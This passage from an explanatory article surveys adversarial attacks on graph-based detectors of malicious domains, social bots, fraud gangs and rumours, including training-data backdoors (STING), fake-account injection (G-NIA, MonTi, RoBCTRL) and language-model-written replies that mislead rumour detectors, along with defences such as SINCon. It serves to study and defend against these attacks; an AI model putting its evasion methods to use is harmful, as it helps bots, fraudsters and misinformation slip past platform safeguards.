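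Galloway and colleagues also found that false IP links did little by themselves, though they worked much better when combined with other changes. Alone, they made the researchers' own detector label 10% of malicious domains as benign, and they were ineffective against a commercial detector. Removing the features that describe domains on shared IP addresses reduced the 10% to zero, but it also lowered the share of malicious domains caught from 99.1% to 97.3% and raised the share of benign domains wrongly flagged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

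In a related field, *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training on attacked examples made detectors of malicious network traffic much more robust, though none caught everything.

Such training may not help if the attacker can tamper with the training data. *STING* (Anan, Nazzal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of MintA's designers, planted a pattern in the features and links of the attacker's domains while the detector was learning. The pattern then served as a backdoor that triggered the verdict the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded more than 88% of the time and lowered accuracy on legitimate domains by no more than 4%. It also overcame training on attacked examples and both kinds of defence that had failed against MintA.

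## Fake accounts and fraud gangs: adding an account to cover others

MintA's attacker changes domains that are already in use, and each change can expose a sibling domain. On a social network or a review site, an attacker can instead leave the existing accounts unchanged and open a new one. The attacker controls all of the new account's content, and message passing carries that content to the account's neighbours.

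Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, argue that adding a node is more practical than editing one, because few attackers have the access needed to change someone else's post or profile. A GCN also gives more weight to neighbours with few links, which favours a new account with a single link.

Tao and colleagues' attack, G-NIA, trains a neural network to generate the new node's features and choose its single link, either to the target or to one of the target's neighbours. On a network of Reddit posts, it raised a GCN's error rate on the targets from 8% to 99.9%. The attack could set each of the continuous features there anywhere between the lowest and highest values in the data. When the attacker did not know the detector and designed the node using a surrogate GCN, the attack raised a different GNN's error rate from 8% to 95% on Reddit,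 but only from 21% to 36% on Citeseer, where features are words.

When Tao and colleagues replaced parts of the attack with random choices, it weakened most without the calculated features. Choosing the link at random cut its effect by about half. The average post in that network has 3.7 neighbours, so a random link usually goes to one of them instead of the target, and the new content reaches the target only after two hops.

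### A fabricated follower for a social bot

In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) adapted G-NIA to attack detectors of social bots, fake accounts that can amplify some discussions and manipulate public opinion. The attack adds a new account to hide a target bot. Because the new account is also a bot, Wang and colleagues wanted the detector to label both as human. In their survey, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe two attacks on graph-based fake-account detectors, this one and another that changes the target's own numbers, such as its follower count.

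The attacker cannot see the detector, so the attack starts by training a surrogate on profiles, links and known labels. The surrogate uses four kinds of information about each account: its description, its tweets, numbers such as followers and days active, and yes-or-no properties such as whether it is verified. It turns each kind into a list of numbers and joins the four lists into one, called the account's embedding. It then passes the embeddings through a relational GCN (R-GCN), which has separate weights for each type of link:

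$$x_i'=\Theta_{\text{self}}\,x_i+\sum_r\frac{1}{|E_r(i)|}\sum_{j\in E_r(i)}\Theta_r\,x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of account $i$, $E_r(i)$ is the set of accounts linked to it by type $r$ ("friend" or "follow"), and the $\Theta$ terms are learned weights. Averaging each type separately can give a new account a lot of influence. If the target has 50 links of one type and one of the other, a new account linked by the rarer type contributes half of that type's average. In a plain average over the target and all its neighbours, it would contribute only 1/53.

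A small neural network then generates an embedding for the new account from the target's embedding, the average embedding of the target's neighbours, and the surrogate's weights for "bot" and "human". A second network chooses the link. Wang and colleagues trained the two together to minimise

$$\sum_b\big(S'_{b,\text{bot}}-S'_{b,\text{human}}\big)$$

where $S'$ is the surrogate's probability for each label of target bot $b$ after the new account joins. This sum covers only the targets, so it does not directly reward the new account for passing as human. Most new accounts passed anyway, perhaps because features that make a neighbour look human also make the account itself look human.

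An embedding is not something an attacker can enter into a profile, so Wang and colleagues trained another network to reverse the surrogate's encoding. For the numerical properties, it minimises

$$\sum|\hat n-n|+0.01\sum|\phi(W\hat n+b)-x_n|$$

where $n$ contains an account's true numbers, $\hat n$ the recovered ones and $x_n$ their part of the embedding. The first term compares the numbers themselves. The second encodes the recovered numbers again and checks that they produce the same embedding. A similar network recovers the yes-or-no properties.

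Wang and colleagues set the new account's description and tweets to zero rather than trying to recover text, so the account has none. They also forced the recovered numbers into ranges an attacker could achieve, with no followers, at most 100 days of activity and at most 5,000 followed accounts. The average account in TwiBot-22, one of their two Twitter datasets, had been active for 2,128 days and had 41,230 followers. The added link is always a "follow", which is easy to create.

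### How much the new account contributed

Wang and colleagues attacked four GNNs used for bot detection. Like R-GCN, HGT and Simple-HGN are designed for networks with several types of link. The table gives the results on TwiBot-22, including tests in which the team gave the new account the target's embedding or chose its link at random.

| Detector | Targets passed: full attack | Targets passed: copied embedding | Targets passed: random link | New accounts flagged: full attack | New accounts flagged: copied embedding |
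|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 2.7% | 39.2% |
| HGT | 89.4% | 84.4% | 86.5% | 5.4% | 26.9% |
| Simple-HGN | 74.9% | 74.1% | 75.5% | 7.4% | 37.5% |
| R-GCN | 73.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 12.9% | 35.3% |

The success rates are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not report how many targets the detector already labelled human before the attack. About 9% of the accounts in the parts of TwiBot-22 they used were bots, so a detector that labelled every account human would be right about 91% of the time, and any attack on it would have a success rate of 100%.

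Giving a bot a new neighbour with a copy of its own embedding should not make the bot look more human, yet this worked about as well as the full attack against Simple-HGN and R-GCN. The copies were not exact, because the attack still removed their text and limited their numerical values. The result suggests that either many targets had already passed as human or almost any blank new account would have helped them. The calculated content more clearly helped the new account itself, which the detectors flagged much less often, although these rates varied widely between runs.

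The choice of link hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the data omitted many of the targets' neighbours, which left few links to choose from. Even the random version linked the new account to the target or one of its neighbours, so the test does not measure how much the link itself contributed.

The evidence from the other dataset, Cresci-2015, is stronger. About 95% of the targets passed all four detectors, which flagged almost none of the new accounts. *RoBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that six GNNs were 92% to 95% accurate on this dataset before any attack. Since bots make up 63% of the dataset, GNNs that accurate could have missed at most about 13% of them. If Wang and colleagues' detectors were similarly accurate, most of the targets that passed did so because of the attack.

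The choice of surrogate mainly affected whether the new account itself was caught. With a plain GCN as the surrogate, 75% to 84% of the targets on TwiBot-22 still evaded detection, but the detectors flagged 67% to 80% of the new accounts. An attacker who cannot query the detector would not know this in advance. An attack trained on one part of TwiBot-22 worked about as well on the other parts, so the attacker does not have to train a new one for each community.

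### MonTi: hiding a whole gang

A fraud gang may want to get many items past a detector at once. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, designed an attack for this purpose called MonTi, which adds a batch of new nodes around the gang. They tested it on three networks:

- GossipCop-S contains 16,488 news articles, of which 3,898 are fake. A link joins two articles that several of the same Twitter users shared. A gang is a set of fake articles shared by one user.
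- YelpChi contains 45,900 reviews, of which 6,656 are fake. A link joins reviews by the same user, reviews that give a product the same rating, or reviews of a product from the same month. A gang is a set of fake reviews by one user, or of one product in one month.
- LifeIns contains 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, of which 1,264 are fraudulent. Experts defined the links and helped to group the fraudulent claims into gangs.

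The gangs in the test data averaged about 12 articles, 5 reviews or 6 claims. To hide them, MonTi could add several times as many new items: an average of 52 articles with 2,356 links, 25 reviews with 2,120 links, or 19 claims with 130 links.

MonTi begins by choosing up to 128 other nodes within two hops of the gang as possible places to attach the new nodes. It then processes the gang, these candidates and the new nodes together in a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, in which every item's representation can draw on those of all the others. The new nodes start as random numbers. Each comes out with a representation $z_u$ that takes account of the gang and the other new nodes, and MonTi uses it to produce both the node's features and its links:

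$$\hat x_u=x_{\min}+\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_az_u+b_a)\odot(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$$

$$e_{uv}=\cos(W_ez_u+b_e,\;W_ez_v+b_e)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the first formula places each feature between the lowest and highest values in the data. For the yes-or-no features in LifeIns, MonTi instead sets the highest-scoring features to yes, matching the number an average claim has. The second formula scores a possible link between new node $u$ and any node $v$ by how similar their transformed representations are.

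Every new node gets one link to a member of the gang. The remaining links go to whichever pairs score highest overall, so one new node may have many links and another only a few. Earlier attacks usually choose a node's features and links one after the other, and those that add several nodes give each the same number of links.

MonTi trains against a surrogate to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(s'_{t,\text{fraud}}-s'_{t,\text{benign}},\,0\big)$$

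where $T$ is the gang and $s'$ contains the surrogate's scores after the attack. An item that already passes adds nothing to this sum, so MonTi gains nothing by making it look even more innocent and concentrates on items that the surrogate still flags. As in Wang and colleagues' attack, the objective does not require the new nodes themselves to pass.

### Results against fraud detectors

In their main tests, Choi and colleagues used a GCN as the surrogate and attacked three fraud detectors. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN choose which of a node's neighbours to use partly by how similar they are to it. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels and puts unlabelled ones in a separate group. The comparison included the injection attacks G-NIA, TDGIA, Cluster Attack and G²A2C.

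| Network and detector | Gang items passed: no attack | Gang items passed: best earlier attack | Gang items passed: MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 60.7% | 88.4% |
| GossipCop-S, PC-GNN | 55.6% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| GossipCop-S, GAGA | 21.7% | 25.8% | 41.3% |
| YelpChi, CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| YelpChi, PC-GNN | 59.1% | 63.6% | 94.2% |
| YelpChi, GAGA | 28.0% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
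| LifeIns, CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| LifeIns, PC-GNN | 16.2% | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| LifeIns, GAGA | 15.7% | 23.4% | 27.3% |

MonTi was very effective against two of the detectors on news and reviews, but it added only 2 to 12 percentage points to the share of insurance claims that passed. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the yes-or-no features in LifeIns, which limit what the attack can add, and to the larger gangs and denser links in GossipCop-S.

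The comparison favours MonTi because the earlier attacks were not designed for gangs. Choi and colleagues had to extend G-NIA to add several new nodes and G²A2C to handle several targets. G²A2C then ran out of memory on two of the networks, and Cluster Attack did not finish within five days on LifeIns.

Knowing the type of detector did not always help the attacker. On YelpChi, 32% of the gang's reviews evaded CARE-GNN when MonTi used CARE-GNN as its surrogate, compared with 56% when it used a GCN. A simpler surrogate may give the attack clearer guidance than one that filters each node's neighbours.

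Choi and colleagues also tested how much content and links each contributed on GossipCop-S. In one version, they gave each new node the features of a randomly chosen article, and in another they placed the links at random.

| Detector | No attack | Random content | Random links | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 78.2% | 79.6% | 88.8% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 89.9% |
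| GAGA | 21.7% | 25.7% | 39.3% | 43.7% |

Against CARE-GNN, the version with random content still achieved about three quarters of the full attack's gain. This is probably because 76% of the articles are genuine, so random content mostly comes from genuine articles, and dozens of genuine-looking neighbours can hide a fake one. Against GAGA, random content achieved less than a fifth of the gain, while random links achieved four fifths. Content that works on CARE-GNN may fail on GAGA because GAGA puts the new nodes in its unlabelled group. MonTi's flexible division of links between nodes added only 1 to 2 points.

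Larger gangs gained much more from the attack, but they also had larger budgets. When a gang and its direct neighbours totalled at most 10 nodes, the budget formula allowed one new node with at most nine links, which raised the share of gang items that passed the detector by 7 to 12 percentage points. When they totalled more than 1,000 nodes, the formula allowed at least 50 new nodes, and the share rose by 27 to 44 points. A single new node can therefore help a gang evade a purpose-built fraud detector, but the gain is much smaller than in the headline results.

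Error rates on nodes outside the gang barely changed. This does not rule out local side effects like those Takahashi found, because a dozen changed labels among the about 6,600 articles in the GossipCop-S test set would move the error rate by less than 0.2 points.

### RoBCTRL: adding links from many bots

RoBCTRL adds links from 200 bots under the attacker's control to chosen accounts. Of these bots, 150 are existing accounts and 50 are generated by a diffusion model, which adds noise to a real user's features and reconstructs a slightly different version. The attack learns by trial and error which links to add, and is rewarded whenever a surrogate GCN mislabels a target. Yang and colleagues tested it on six general-purpose GNNs, not on specialised bot detectors. On Cresci-2015, adding about 2,100 links, or 15% of the original number, lowered accuracy from 92–95% to 45–63%. On MGTAB, a much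 denser Twitter network, the attack added about 6,000 links, only 0.35% of the total, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The effect on MGTAB is uncertain, though, because another test in the paper found larger falls there, including one from 84% to 52%. On Cresci-2015, most of the fall in the GCN's accuracy did not depend on the generated accounts. Links from existing automated bots alone lowered it from 92% to 74%, and adding the other two groups of bots, including the generated accounts, lowered it to 63%.

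### What would differ on a live platform

None of these attacks needs access to the detector, but all assume the attacker knows a lot about the network. The attacker trains each surrogate on known labels from the same network as the detector. Yang and colleagues also assume the attacker can see every post, profile and friendship. An outsider can collect public profiles but usually does not know which accounts the platform has labelled. A platform can also use information that outsiders cannot collect, such as IP addresses and the share of an account's friend requests that others accept.

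The test networks also have far fewer links per account than a real platform, so one new follower has much more influence in the tests. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan note that labelled accounts in such datasets are often far apart, with many of the links around them missing. In the version of Cresci-2015 that Yang and colleagues used, 5,301 accounts share 14,220 links, or about five per account. But according to the profile data that Wang and colleagues report, the average account there followed 386 others and had 246 followers.

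Checking account age alone would probably not stop the new accounts. The detectors in Wang and colleagues' tests used the number of active days as a feature and still passed most accounts at most 100 days old. Ignoring links from such young accounts would have blocked the attack, but an attacker could open accounts early and wait. Requiring mutual links would not help much either, because the attacker also owns the target. Checks at registration would be a greater obstacle for a gang that needs dozens of accounts, since a platform can notice many registrations from one IP address.

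A better check would compare the new account's profile with its activity. The attack lets an account's profile list 5,000 followed accounts while the account has one link in the graph. On TwiBot-22, it also allows up to 40,000 "statuses" within 100 days. The paper describes this feature as the number of public lists that include the account, but on Twitter "statuses" normally means posts, in which case an account with no text could average up to 400 posts a day.

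The links that MonTi adds are less realistic than a single follow. On YelpChi, a gang could not freely choose 83 links for a new review, because a review's links depend on its author, product, rating and date. Posting the review would also create every other link that these imply, including links to honest reviews that MonTi might have avoided. On GossipCop-S, a new article is linked to another only when several users share both, so the gang would also need accounts to share the new article. MonTi's links don't have to follow these rules, so a real gang would probably hide fewer items than MonTi did in the tests.

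## Rumour detectors misled by a reply

Some rumour detectors classify a post partly by its replies, so a new reply can change the classification of a post that nobody has edited. Almost anyone can write a reply, and it needs only one link, to the message it answers, whereas MonTi needed dozens of invented links to hide a gang. Researchers at Penn State showed in 2020 that added comments could make fake-news detectors classify false stories as true and true stories as false.

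### One verdict for a whole conversation

Graph-based rumour detectors represent a conversation as a tree, with the source post as the root and each reply as a node linked to the message it answers. Replies are useful evidence because people often question or rebut false claims. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 as a detector and prompted it to look for rebuttals and conflicts in the comments. Without that instruction, it labelled a true report of a road accident as fake because commenters expressed shock but did not confirm the story.

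A graph-based rumour detector turns each message into numbers and runs message passing along the tree. It then pools all the representations into one:

$$s=R\big(h_1,h_2,\dots,h_n\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the final representation of message $i$, and $R$ is usually the mean or the maximum. The detector uses $s$ to label the whole conversation and does not label individual replies.

Pooling removes the distance limit that protects individual nodes, because even a reply many hops below the source post enters $s$ directly. But each conversation is a separate graph, so the new reply cannot change the verdict on another conversation unless the detector later trains on that reply.

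A detector might average the scores of all the messages in a conversation and flag the conversation if the average is above zero. If a conversation has 11 messages with an average score of 0.2, the total is 2.2, so an attacker can bring the average below zero by adding two replies that score −1.5 each. With 101 messages and the same average, the attacker needs 14 such replies.

Message passing gives the posts unequal weights. If a source post has nine direct replies and the detector does one round of plain averaging before pooling, the source post has 46% of the weight and each reply has 6%, because every reply's representation now includes the source post. The attacker can add replies but cannot edit the source post.

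Attackers lack access to other people's posts, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues give two more reasons in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors* (2025) why attackers would add replies instead of making other changes. An extra edge between existing messages would break the tree structure, and the platform may keep a record if attackers delete their own posts.

### Replies written by a language model

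Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*, criticised earlier attacks for assuming access to the detector, a well-chosen surrogate or the ability to modify user data. Their attack, HMIA-LLM, uses a language model to write replies, and they tested it on four detectors and three datasets.

*SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack's steps and proposes a defence against it. The language model first writes a message on the same broad topic as the source post but as different from it in meaning as possible. The attack then scores the similarity between the two, and if the score is above 0.35, the language model tries again with the score as feedback. Next, the attack attaches the message to the part of the conversation with the highest estimated influence. It repeats these steps until the detector labels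 the rumour a non-rumour or the attack has added 50 messages.

The attack exploits homophily in meaning, since replies normally resemble the post they discuss, but this similarity could also expose the attack. Jin and colleagues found that messages within most conversations in two Twitter datasets were very similar, so an unusual reply might stand out. Their own attack, which plants a pattern in the training data, therefore requires each added reply to resemble the message it answers.

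### How SINCon evens out influence

SINCon trains the detector so that no small group of messages has much more influence on its prediction than the others. It keeps every message, unlike defences that filter out suspicious neighbours.

It estimates a message's influence from its links:

$$I_u=\sqrt{d_u d_v}$$

where $d_u$ is the number of links that message $u$ has, and $v$ is either $u$ itself or one of its neighbours. The score does not depend on the text or on the detector's verdict. The formula gives several values for a message with several neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how to combine them. The following example uses the largest.

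*Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* (Cui and Jia, 2025) reports that conversations in a dataset from Weibo, a Chinese social network, have about 804 replies on average. About 523 of these answer the source post directly, and only 51 of those direct replies have answers themselves. In such a conversation, the source post scores 523. A direct reply with three answers scores $\sqrt{4\times523}$, or about 46, and each of those answers scores only 2 if nobody has answered it. An unanswered direct reply scores about 23.

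SINCon calls the top 10% of messages important and the bottom 10% unimportant. In the example, the important ones are the source post, the 51 answered replies and 28 of the unanswered direct replies. The unimportant ones are all deeper in the tree.

During training, SINCon makes two extra copies of each conversation, one with the important messages masked and one with the unimportant messages masked. Let $s_i$ be the pooled representation of conversation $i$, and let $s_i^{+}$ and $s_i^{-}$ be those of the two copies. With $e(a,b)=\exp(\cos(a,b)/\tau)$ as a measure of similarity, where the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply it rises, the added training loss is

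$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{e(s_i^{+},s_i^{-})+e(s_i,s_i^{+})+e(s_i,s_i^{-})}{\sum_j\big[e(s_i,s_j)+\mathbb 1_{j\ne i}\,(e(s_i,s_j^{+})+e(s_i,s_j^{-}))\big]}$$

The first term in the numerator rewards the detector for representing the two masked copies alike, so that losing important messages matters no more than losing unimportant ones. The other two terms reward it for keeping both copies close to the original, so that losing either group matters little. The denominator pushes the representations of different conversations apart. Without it, the detector could maximise the numerator by representing every conversation identically.

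This is called a contrastive loss, and SINCon adds it to the ordinary training error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(G)+\alpha_1\big[\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(G^{+})+\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(G^{-})\big]+\alpha_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{SINCon}}$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}$ is the labelling error on the original conversations $G$ and the masked copies $G^{+}$ and $G^{-}$. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the added terms.

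The reasoning resembles that behind Torkamani's robust classifier, which spread its weight over many words. An attacker will put a reply in the position with the most weight. If that position has 20% of the weight in a 50-message conversation, the reply does ten times as much damage as it would if every position had an equal 2%.

However, weighting messages evenly does not protect against large numbers of replies. Fifty new messages in a conversation of 50 would have half the total weight. SINCon also trains the detector to cope with missing messages, which does not guarantee that it can cope with the new ones the attack adds.

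### Results before and after the defence

Zhang and colleagues used 992 conversations from Twitter and 4,664 from Weibo, about half of them rumours. The Twitter conversations had 1,111 posts on average and the Weibo conversations had 816, but some had only 10, so the attacker's 50 messages could outnumber the original posts by five to one.

They tested three detectors. BiGCN runs one GCN down the tree from the source post and another up from the replies. GARD learns how the content of a conversation develops, and GACL includes training meant to resist noise and attacks. The table shows each detector's accuracy when the attacker used that same detector to plan the attack.

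| Detector and network | No attack: ordinary training | No attack: SINCon | Attacked: ordinary training | Attacked: SINCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN, Twitter | 89.8% | 90.2% | 76.0% | 88.3% |
| BiGCN, Weibo | 91.4% | 90.9% | 64.6% | 87.0% |
| GACL, Twitter | 87.5% | 85.8% | 53.5% | 82.5% |
| GACL, Weibo | 92.0% | 90.4% | 49.3% | 85.4% |
| GARD, Twitter | 89.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 77.1% |
| GARD, Weibo | 93.1% | 91.7% | 71.9% | 82.3% |

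Across all 18 combinations of surrogate, detector and network, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points and at most 2.7.

The attack changes only rumours, and it is unclear whether the figures under attack cover only rumours or all conversations. If they cover all conversations, GACL's 49.3% on Weibo means that it missed nearly every rumour, but if they cover only rumours, it still caught about half.

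The attacker also used the same influence score as the defence. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about SINCon and chose a different place for each reply, and they did not report how much harm a single reply does.

### Did even influence provide the protection?

Zhang and colleagues also tested BiGCN with parts of SINCon changed or removed.

| Training | Twitter: no attack | Twitter: attacked | Weibo: no attack | Weibo: attacked |
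|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 76.0% | 91.4% | 64.6% |
| Full SINCon | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Random messages masked | 82.0% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 80.2% |
| No messages masked | 87.5% | 87.3% | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| No contrastive loss | 89.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 75.0% |

On Twitter, SINCon gave almost all of its protection even when it masked nothing. Without masking, the two copies are identical to the original, so the contrastive loss can only push different conversations apart. Most of the gain on Twitter therefore seems to come from something other than making the nodes' influence more even.

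Masking appears to matter more on Weibo, but this is doubtful because the attacked figure without masking, 76.04%, is identical to the figure for ordinary training on Twitter and may be a copying error. The last row, which omits the contrastive loss, is also hard to explain. Its only addition to ordinary training on Weibo is the error on the masked copies, which has a weight of just 0.0001, yet accuracy without an attack fell by almost 9 points.

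### The most informative replies

If a few replies contain most of the evidence, a detector that gives all messages similar influence should lose accuracy. Published results suggest that replies do differ in how much evidence they contain. When Cui and Jia removed more and more of the unanswered direct replies, which make up about 59% of an average Weibo conversation, BiGCN's accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

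Cui and Jia then built a detector that favours replies that received answers. It also trains on altered copies of each conversation, but never drops the source post and is less likely to drop messages that started a discussion. On Weibo, it reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% when it altered messages at random and 92.7% for a GCN trained without altered copies. On one of the Twitter datasets, the figures were 86.7%, 83.7% and 82.2%.

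SINCon does nearly the opposite, since the messages it treats as important and masks include the source post and most of the replies that were themselves answered. It loses 1.4 points on average, about as much as Cui and Jia gained on Weibo by favouring these messages over random ones. Evening out the messages' influence therefore probably discards some evidence, but not much on average, perhaps because several replies often make the same point.

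The average could hide larger losses in conversations where only one person knows the facts. If a single witness rebuts a rumour and the other replies express shock, SINCon trains the detector to reach the same verdict without the witness's reply. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for such conversations. But a detector that relies heavily on one rebuttal is easier to mislead with a false one. Cui and Jia did not test any attack. An attacker with two accounts could answer their own reply so that it looks like the start of a discussion.

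### Training on malicious comments

Another defence is to train the detector on examples of the attack. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) used three language models to write comments that distort facts, confuse the argument or manipulate emotions. Their detector pools a news item with its comments but does not use a reply tree.

As the number of added comments rose from zero to three, the average error rate rose from 14.5% to 28.7%. Emotional comments did the most damage. After each round of training, CogniDir measures how vulnerable the detector is to each type of comment and sets that type's share of the next round's examples to

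$$p_j=\frac{s_j+1}{\sum_k(s_k+1)}$$

where $s_j$ is a vulnerability score based on the detector's accuracy and confidence. This training cut the average success rate of the attacks to 11.6%. On one Weibo dataset, it raised the F1 score under attack from 0.79 to 0.95. However, the training and test comments came from the same three language models, and Tong and colleagues did not thoroughly test comments from others. SINCon doesn't need examples of malicious comments, so it avoids this particular dependence.

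### Changing who shares a story

An attacker can also mislead a detector without writing anything. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors that link users to the news stories they have shared. These detectors label each story individually, so a share affects a story through message passing instead of being pooled with it.

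In the direct version of the attack, an account with a history of sharing real news shares the fake story. In the indirect version, an account that has already shared the fake story shares real stories, which become two-hop neighbours of the fake one. The attacker knows the type of GNN and can see the whole network, but does not know the detector's weights. A program learns by trial and error which shares to add for bots, partly automated accounts and paid workers.

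The detectors were a GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On stories checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the GCN mislabelled 92% of the targeted fake stories after the indirect attack, compared with 45% after random shares. For GAT the figures were 33% and 14%, and for GraphSAGE 28% and 13%. These rates include stories that the detectors mislabelled before the attack. GAT and GraphSAGE already mislabelled 14% and 20% of PolitiFact stories, so random shares probably had little effect on them.

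Widely shared stories were harder to attack, as well-connected nodes are in other settings. When the attacker used only 10 paid-worker accounts, the GCN misclassified 30% of fake stories with fewer than 10 shares, but only 6% of those with more than 100.

Wang and colleagues considered reply trees impractical to attack, because an attacker would need many accounts and simple checks for unusual activity would catch them. Language models have since made the replies easy to write, but they have not made it easier to get the accounts needed to post them. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) also adds shares, but its attack is designed for cases where the attacker doesn't know what kind of graph the detector builds.

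To counter these attacks, Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms look at the other stories shared by accounts that spread a suspicious one, including accounts with a good record. Checking the text of new messages would not stop the attacks, because the added shares can all be of true stories.

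## When the edit has to be real text

A language model wrote the replies that misled the rumour detectors, so each was a message that someone could post. Most other attacks on content produce a list of numbers, and the attacker must then write a post that the detector would turn into those numbers. Often no such post exists. When one does, it may be a jumble of words, and rewriting it as readable prose can remove its effect.

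The size of this gap depends on the encoder, the program that turns text into features. A bag-of-words encoder records which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in a text, so no text can produce PoisonProbe's fractional values. Any set of whole words from the vocabulary can be written out as a text, but making that text readable is harder because readable sentences leave out some of the words the attacker wants and add others.

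Suppose a detector flags any node that scores above zero, and the target scores 0.4. The attacker's planned edit to a neighbour contains five words that each lower the target's score by 0.1, so the score would fall to −0.1 and the target would no longer be flagged. The readable version has room for only four of those words and needs three others that each raise the score by 0.1. The score therefore falls only to 0.3, and the target stays flagged.

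Encoders based on language models are harder to work backwards from because they turn a text into hundreds of numbers, none of which stands for a particular word. One such encoder, GTR, always produces a vector of length 1, so its outputs lie on the surface of a sphere. Attacks usually let each number vary separately between the lowest and highest values in the data, and most of the vectors this allows are far from the sphere. The vectors of readable texts cover only a small part of the sphere.

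Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, measured how much of an attack's effect remains when the attacker has to supply text. After training the detector, they added new nodes to three networks of scientific papers and left all existing text unchanged. The attacker could see the whole network and every label outside the test set, but not the detector. The budget was large, allowing 60 new papers with 20 links each on Cora, which increased the number of links by 23%.

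### Turning vectors back into sentences

Lei and colleagues' first design, ITGIA, calculates damaging GTR vectors and then uses a program called Vec2Text to turn them into text. Vec2Text had recovered 66% of short ordinary texts from their vectors, but the attack's vectors are unlike those of ordinary text. When they encoded the recovered text again, its cosine similarity to the intended vector averaged only 0.14 on Cora, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

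They then added a term to the attack's objective that rewards similarity between new nodes and the nodes they link to. This kept the vectors closer to those of real papers and raised the similarity to 0.67, but it also weakened the vectors.

Another design, VTGIA, doesn't use vectors and instead prompts GPT-3.5 to write disruptive papers. One prompt is for a paper unlike the new node's neighbours, another is for a paper on an unrelated subject such as sport or art, and a third is for a paper that could belong to every category. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN that used GTR. The text rows all use the same method of placing links, while the vector row gives the best result from five methods.

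| Content of the new nodes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.2% | 75.9% | 87.9% |
| Vectors with no text | 31.1% | 21.5% | 38.3% |
| Text recovered from vectors | 71.4% | 69.4% | 59.0% |
| Text recovered from vectors kept close to real papers | 65.8% | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| Text from the most damaging prompt | 80.8% | 73.3% | 77.5% |

On Cora, the vectors reduced the detector's performance by 56 percentage points, the recovered text by 16 to 21, and the prompted text by 6. The recovered text was incoherent, so a human reader would notice it. The prompted text read well but had little effect, perhaps because a paper about sport, like the emptied texts in Single-Node's tests, does not point towards any particular wrong category.

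### Choosing the words before the sentences

The most successful design, WTGIA, represents text as a bag of words with a vocabulary of 500. It starts each new node with no words and repeatedly adds those with the largest gradient, up to a limit. It then gives the list to a language model, which has to write a text of ordinary length that contains all the listed words and no other words from the vocabulary. A text that meets both conditions reproduces the planned vector exactly.

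An average Cora text contains about 30 of the 500 words, which leaves 470 to avoid. These are too many to list in a prompt, so with GPT-3.5 the attack specified only the words to include. The researchers ran Llama 3 themselves, so they could also suppress the forbidden words during generation by making their probabilities negligible, which made the attack stronger. After each draft, the model was prompted with the required words that were still missing, and after three rounds the attack kept the draft with the most required words.

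Lei and colleagues also worked out how many harmful words a text can contain and still resemble the target. Suppose the target contains $k$ vocabulary words, and the new text contains $m$, of which $a$ also appear in the target. Their cosine similarity is $a/\sqrt{km}$. If a detector ignores links between nodes whose similarity is below $c$, the attacker needs at least $c\sqrt{mk}$ shared words, which leaves room for

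$$b=m-c\sqrt{mk}$$

words that favour other categories, rounded down. With 30 words in each text and a threshold of 0.1, three shared words are enough, and the other 27 can all be harmful. A low similarity threshold therefore hardly restricts the attacker. The need to fit the words into readable prose restricts the attacker much more.

In the experiments, a larger word budget kept strengthening the attack when it worked directly on vectors, but when it had to produce text, the language model left out a growing share of the required words as the budget rose. On Cora and Citeseer, the text attack was strongest when a text had to use about 10% of the vocabulary, or 50 words, and weaker beyond that. On PubMed, GPT-3.5 failed to write anything meaningful once it had to stay on topic and use 15% of the vocabulary. Requiring the text to stay on topic also weakened the attack at ordinary budgets.

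Both language models are old, and a current one could probably include more of the words before its text became incoherent. Another common check, a simpler version of Nettack's word test, forbids pairs of words that never appear together in the original texts. On Cora, this rule excluded almost nothing, because about 97% of the word pairs in the vocabulary already appeared together.

### When the defender changes the encoder

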